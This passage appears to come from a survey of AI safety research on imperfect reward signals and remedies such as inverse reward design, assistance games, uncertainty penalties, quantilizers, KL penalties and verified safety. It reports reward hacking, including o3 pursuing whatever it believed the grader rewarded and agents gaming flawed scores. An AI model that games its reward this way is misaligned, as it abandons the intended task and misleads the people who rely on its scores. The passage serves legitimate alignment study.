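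Language models don't have a fixed place in this table. In the promise test, the late version of o3 behaved as if it had a replaceable objective, which was whatever it believed the grader rewarded. However, researchers have not located a score inside it. The same model may rely on habits in ordinary conversation and reason about its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task rather than of the model as a whole.

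## Supplying a better objective or limiting the search

Developers who suspect that a score contains errors can replace it with one that accounts for possible errors, search less hard, or try to prove that the whole system stays within safe limits. Bérczi repaired an evaluator between runs, and Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires knowing the angle between the proxy and the intended value. Other remedies require less knowledge of the particular case, but each still depends on an assumption about what people want.

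### A written score as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the score its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. Designers usually have certain situations in mind and check that the score works there. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a score if it leads to good results in the training environment. If s is the written score and V a possible intended value, then

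P(s | V) ∝ exp(β · V(s)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", V(s) is the average intended value of what a robot using s does in training, and a larger β stands for a more careful designer. The robot starts with a probability for each possible V and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer trained it in a building without vases and scored only speed. The designer may care nothing about vases, or may think that breaking one is as bad as a 20-minute delay. The score works equally well in training either way, so the designer's choice of it is no evidence about whether vases matter. If the robot started with a 5% probability that they do, it still assigns 5% when it encounters one. Route A then has an expected value of −4 − 0.05 × 20 = −5, while route B has −6, so a robot that maximises expected value still breaks the vase.

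Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. The robot samples possible value functions and chooses the plan with the best worst case. If one of them penalises a broken vase, the worst case is −24 for route A and −6 for route B, so the robot takes B.

The experiments used a small grid world called Lavaland. The training maps had only dirt, grass and targets, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that took the written score literally often drove into the lava, and robots that used the new method did so less often. This held even when the robots had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The others did worse because it is harder to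 infer values from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels than on raw readings.

A risk-averse robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

A designer who overlooks something in training causes a worse problem. Suppose the training building did have a vase on route A, and the designer could have written either the plain score or one with a 20-minute penalty. For a designer who cares about vases, the plain score leads to a value of −24 and the penalised score to −6. With β = 0.5, such a designer would write the plain score only about once in 8,100 times, while one who doesn't care would write it 73% of the time. If the robot initially gave vases a 50% chance of mattering, seeing the plain score would lower that to about 1 in 5,900. This inference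 is sensible if the designer watched the vase break and accepted it, but wrong if the designer never looked at what happened in training.

The method assumes that the designer would have noticed bad results in training, rather than that the designer wrote the right score. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot also has to know which scores the designer could have chosen and how a robot would behave under each. The true value function must also be among those the robot considers.

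### Learning the goal from a person

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant share an environment and a reward function, but only the person knows what the function rewards. The assistant has to work out the goal from the person's actions while helping to achieve it. Its reward depends on the true goal, not on the person's approval, so it gains nothing by deceiving them.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant must plan under uncertainty about the goal, and until recently researchers had solved only small ones, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1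 point for each wrong one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, apparently because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour, including these three:

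| Model of the person | Error in predicting human actions (cross-entropy) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximiser built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted them well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a combination of the two.

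With this simulated person, the assistant reduced the blocks the person had to place or remove from 245 to 179, and the share of the house completed rose slightly, from 90.0% to 92.6%. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert saved only about four actions. Real players then built the same house alone and with different assistants, in random order, and rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

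The study with real players is good evidence that the simulated person was accurate enough for this task. But the researchers knew the form of the reward in advance, and during training they could check every block against the plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second model could judge whether the assistant has completed a described task. The assistant would then be maximising that model's judgement, which is a proxy for completing the task.

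### When the assistant misreads people

An assistant with a wrong model of people can misinterpret even clear attempts to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which nothing the person does can help. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

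The robot assumes that people act as they would if they were working alone. Someone who wants the low shape must then place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If b is the robot's initial probability for the low shape, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way they finish the tall shape, as they do whenever b is below 1/3. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because both starting moves are equally good for someone building the tall shape alone.

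Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants the tall shape would do best to start on top, because the robot can then be certain of the goal. A block at the side must therefore mean the low shape, whatever the robot believed before. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if every goal has distinctive moves and the person loses nothing by making them. They tested this only through calculations for this example, without human participants.

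The new robot also depends on an accurate model of people. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, but they start at the side half the time because they don't realise that it matters. The first robot finishes the right shape for all of them and fails everyone else, so it succeeds 80% of the time. The new robot finishes the right shape for everyone who wants the low one but only half of those who want the tall one, so it succeeds 60% of the time. However, people who learn how the new robot interprets their moves can always get the shape they want.

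### Subtracting for uncertainty

A designer can also lower the score of any candidate that it might overrate. Suppose α(x) is at least as large as the score's error on x, and the search returns the candidate x̂ with the highest s(x) − α(x). If x° is the best candidate, then

V(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − α(x̂) ≥ s(x°) − α(x°) ≥ V(x°) − 2α(x°).

The loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the best candidate, however badly the score overrates others. The earlier bound for a perfect search was twice the largest error on any candidate. In the example with a thousand candidates, suppose the designer knew that the score for candidate 1 might be wrong by 1,000 and trusted the other scores. Candidate 1's adjusted score would be 1, and the search would return the best candidate, number 1,000.

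It is hard to find an α that covers the real errors. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate α from how unfamiliar a response is. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal representations of ordinary responses from the language model. The network tends to fail on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward.

They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, drawing up to 512 responses to each question and returning the one with the highest score. They trained the small network only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of responses, followed by the accuracy with 512.

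| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the decline and raised the peak. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The penalty reduced the damage from a bad reward model but could not improve the model itself.

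In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer was also not in the required format, so some of the improvement may come from selecting properly formatted responses. Like minimum Bayes risk decoding, the penalty favours responses similar to those the language model usually writes.

Larger versions of the small network reproduced the representations about twice as accurately but gave slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they could also reproduce unusual responses.

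*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies an uncertainty penalty during reinforcement learning. Its reward model predicts a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. With two ordinary reward models, performance began to fall after about 600 training steps, and two alternatives delayed the decline to about 900. With the new model and a suitable penalty, performance remained stable.

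Both methods assume that the score's mistakes are on candidates that look unusual or whose scores are uncertain, but a score can also be wrong about familiar candidates. If the parcel robot passed hundreds of vases in training and its raters looked only at delivery times, a broken vase would be familiar and the penalty would be small.

### Keeping predictions and preferences apart

Designers can make a score easier to correct later by leaving preferences out of the system's training. Gans studies a system that predicts the probability of an event so that a user can decide whether to act. If acting needlessly carries a loss of 1 and failing to act when the event occurs carries a loss of 9, the user should act whenever the probability is at least 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. If the two losses later become equal, the threshold rises to 50% and the same predictor still works.

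A developer could instead build the 9-to-1 ratio into training. The system might then give nearly the same output for cases with probabilities of 20% and 60%, since the user would act on both. If the costs later change, no new threshold can separate them. Gans proves that, if building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning finer distinctions, training without those preferences is at least as good for every decision problem. This assumes that users can apply the right threshold. If they find probabilities hard to use, built-in preferences can be better.

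This arrangement makes a bad score easier to replace, but someone still has to notice that the score is bad and supply a better one.

### Choosing at random from the top

Other remedies keep the imperfect score and limit the search. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper presented in 2016. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions that people usually take. It ranks these actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, for example, it could draw 1,000 actions from the distribution and pick one of the 10 with the highest scores.

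Let D(x) be the probability of action x under the trusted distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer divides the probabilities of the top actions by q, so that they add up to 1, and gives the rest a probability of 0. If an action lies on the boundary, only part of its probability counts. Therefore

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every x.

Now let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that x does, which the score may ignore completely. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding over all actions gives

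Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(x)c(x).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose the harm c is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, so that expected harm is the probability of a disaster. If q is 0.01, a risk of 1 in 1,000 under the trusted distribution can rise to at most 1 in 10. It reaches that limit if every disastrous action is in the top 1%.

No method that guarantees at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's expected harm, for every possible kind of harm, has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A method that chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does would break this guarantee if only that action were harmful. Within this limit, a method maximises its expected score by choosing the highest-scoring actions as often as allowed, as a quantilizer does.

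In the example with a thousand candidates, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and equal trust in all of them picks from candidate 1 and candidates 992 to 1,000. The average intended value is 896.5, compared with 1 for the perfect search and 500.5 for a random choice. Gans's language model, which gives its overrated third response 2% of the time, shows how the choice of q matters:

| Fraction q | 1 | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
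|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptability | 0.743 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.400 |

The best value, 0.51, excludes the mediocre second response and keeps the overrated one rare. But the designer couldn't find this value without measuring acceptability.

### What the bound requires

To use the bound, a designer has to know how harmful the trusted distribution is. If 3,000 sampled actions cause no disaster, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk per action is below about 1 in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the bound then limits the quantilizer's risk only to about 1 in 10. Lowering that to 1 in 1,000 would take about 300,000 harmless samples. Someone also has to be able to recognise a disaster when it happens.

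MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, points out that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden cost of 1,000, so their hidden effects average zero. If the costly ones score slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those and loses 1,000 each time. This loss is within the bound because the harm c includes only the costs. The average of c under the trusted distribution is 500, and dividing by q gives a limit of 1,000.

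A quantilizer also protects less well against harm from repeated decisions. Suppose disaster follows only if an agent makes the same risky transfer ten times in a row, and the trusted distribution makes it 5% of the time. The chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. If the transfer has the top score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it half the time, and the chance of ten in a row rises by a factor of 10^10, to about 1 in 1,000. Choosing the whole sequence with one quantilizer would limit the factor to 10 but leave less room to improve each decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, on an assumption close to treating the costs of separate decisions as independent.

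*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related guarantee for an agent that can stay in any place, when only a few places report false rewards. Suppose there are 10,000 places with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only the shower reports a falsely high reward. An agent that goes to the place with the highest reported reward may end up in the shower. An agent that picks at random from the roughly 100 places reporting at least 0.99 avoids the shower about 99% of the time and gets an average true reward of at least 0.98.

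*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and a reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring recordings of human play, and they beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true objective in all three games. However, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation of all the recordings only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

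What makes a quantilizer safe also limits what it can achieve. Choosing from the top 1% halves the pool of candidates fewer than seven times, so it will almost never find a plan that the trusted distribution practically never produces. The same limit makes a quantilizer unlikely to build a maximiser if people rarely would, whereas an agent that only needs a high enough score might build one to get it.

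### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Language model developers usually limit reinforcement learning with a penalty instead. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, the standard method chooses the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model before this training, and KL is the divergence used earlier to measure how far a policy has moved. The best solution reweights the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β), as in Gans's model.

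The penalty makes it hard for the policy to adopt rare responses, including good ones. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million tries, and its reward is 1 point higher than that of every other response. With β = 0.1, its probability rises to about 2%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 99.8%. The result is the same whether the response is a good solution or exploits a fault in the reward model, so a β high enough to suppress the exploit will also suppress the solution. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

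A limit on KL divergence is also looser than a quantilizer's limit on each action. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the model made certain responses a billion times more likely with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. A quantilizer could increase a response's probability that much only if q were one billionth or less.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss from best-of-n sampling can grow in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference model's responses. This is because a response with a probability of 1/n can have an error of ε√n and still add only (1/n)(ε√n)² = ε² to the average squared error. The error would hardly be noticeable in a test on typical responses, but a search through n responses will probably find it. With ε = 0.05 and n = 100, the error could be 0.5.

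The same work proposes a penalty based on χ² divergence, which also appears in the *Correlated Proxies* bound. According to Yu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that proposal, the penalty prevents performance from falling as n grows but rarely beats ordinary best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n. They consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including those the reward model judges correctly. Their own penalty depends on each response's representation inside the reward model, which may explain why it raised the peak on GSM8K.

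All these limits depend on the reference policy being acceptable. If people's ordinary behaviour, or the model trained on it, already does serious harm, staying close to it preserves that harm.

### Proving that the whole system is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a verifier to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification, given a world model. The specification defines which of the system's effects on the world are acceptable. The proof could set an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out.

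Suppose a verifier proves that a violation has a probability of at most p in the world model. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any event, and let r be the real probability of harm that the specification doesn't cover. Then

real probability of harm ≤ p + δ + r.

With p = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the limit is 0.061. A perfect proof, with p = 0, would reduce it only to 0.06, because the rest comes from prediction errors (δ) and gaps in the specification (r).

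Critics object that writing the specification is the hard part. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything people care about, and a proof doesn't help anyone write one. Even in mathematics, where meanings are unusually exact, people sometimes mistranslate problems into Lean.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a partial specification may be enough, because preventing particular disasters doesn't require a complete theory of human values. For example, the parcel robot's designer can forbid it from breaking anything without deciding whether a vase is worth 3 minutes or 20. This rules out route A, so the robot takes route B.

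The reply is strongest where engineers can list the serious dangers and measure them, such as excessive pressure in a chemical plant. It is weaker for harms that depend on how people understand a situation, such as deception. A search for the highest score among the permitted plans can also choose one that causes a harm the specification omits. For example, if a fourth route takes 3 minutes but passes through a ward of sleeping patients, the robot will take it and wake them. A safety proof also doesn't show that the system is useful, since a robot that never leaves the mail room can be safe without delivering any mail.

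The verifier is the best-tested part of the proposal. RPX, the checker for rewritten optimisation problems, did well in its tests. But such tests take the model and the specification as given, so they don't estimate δ or r. For an AI system that acts among people, estimating r would mean looking for harms that nobody had thought to write down.
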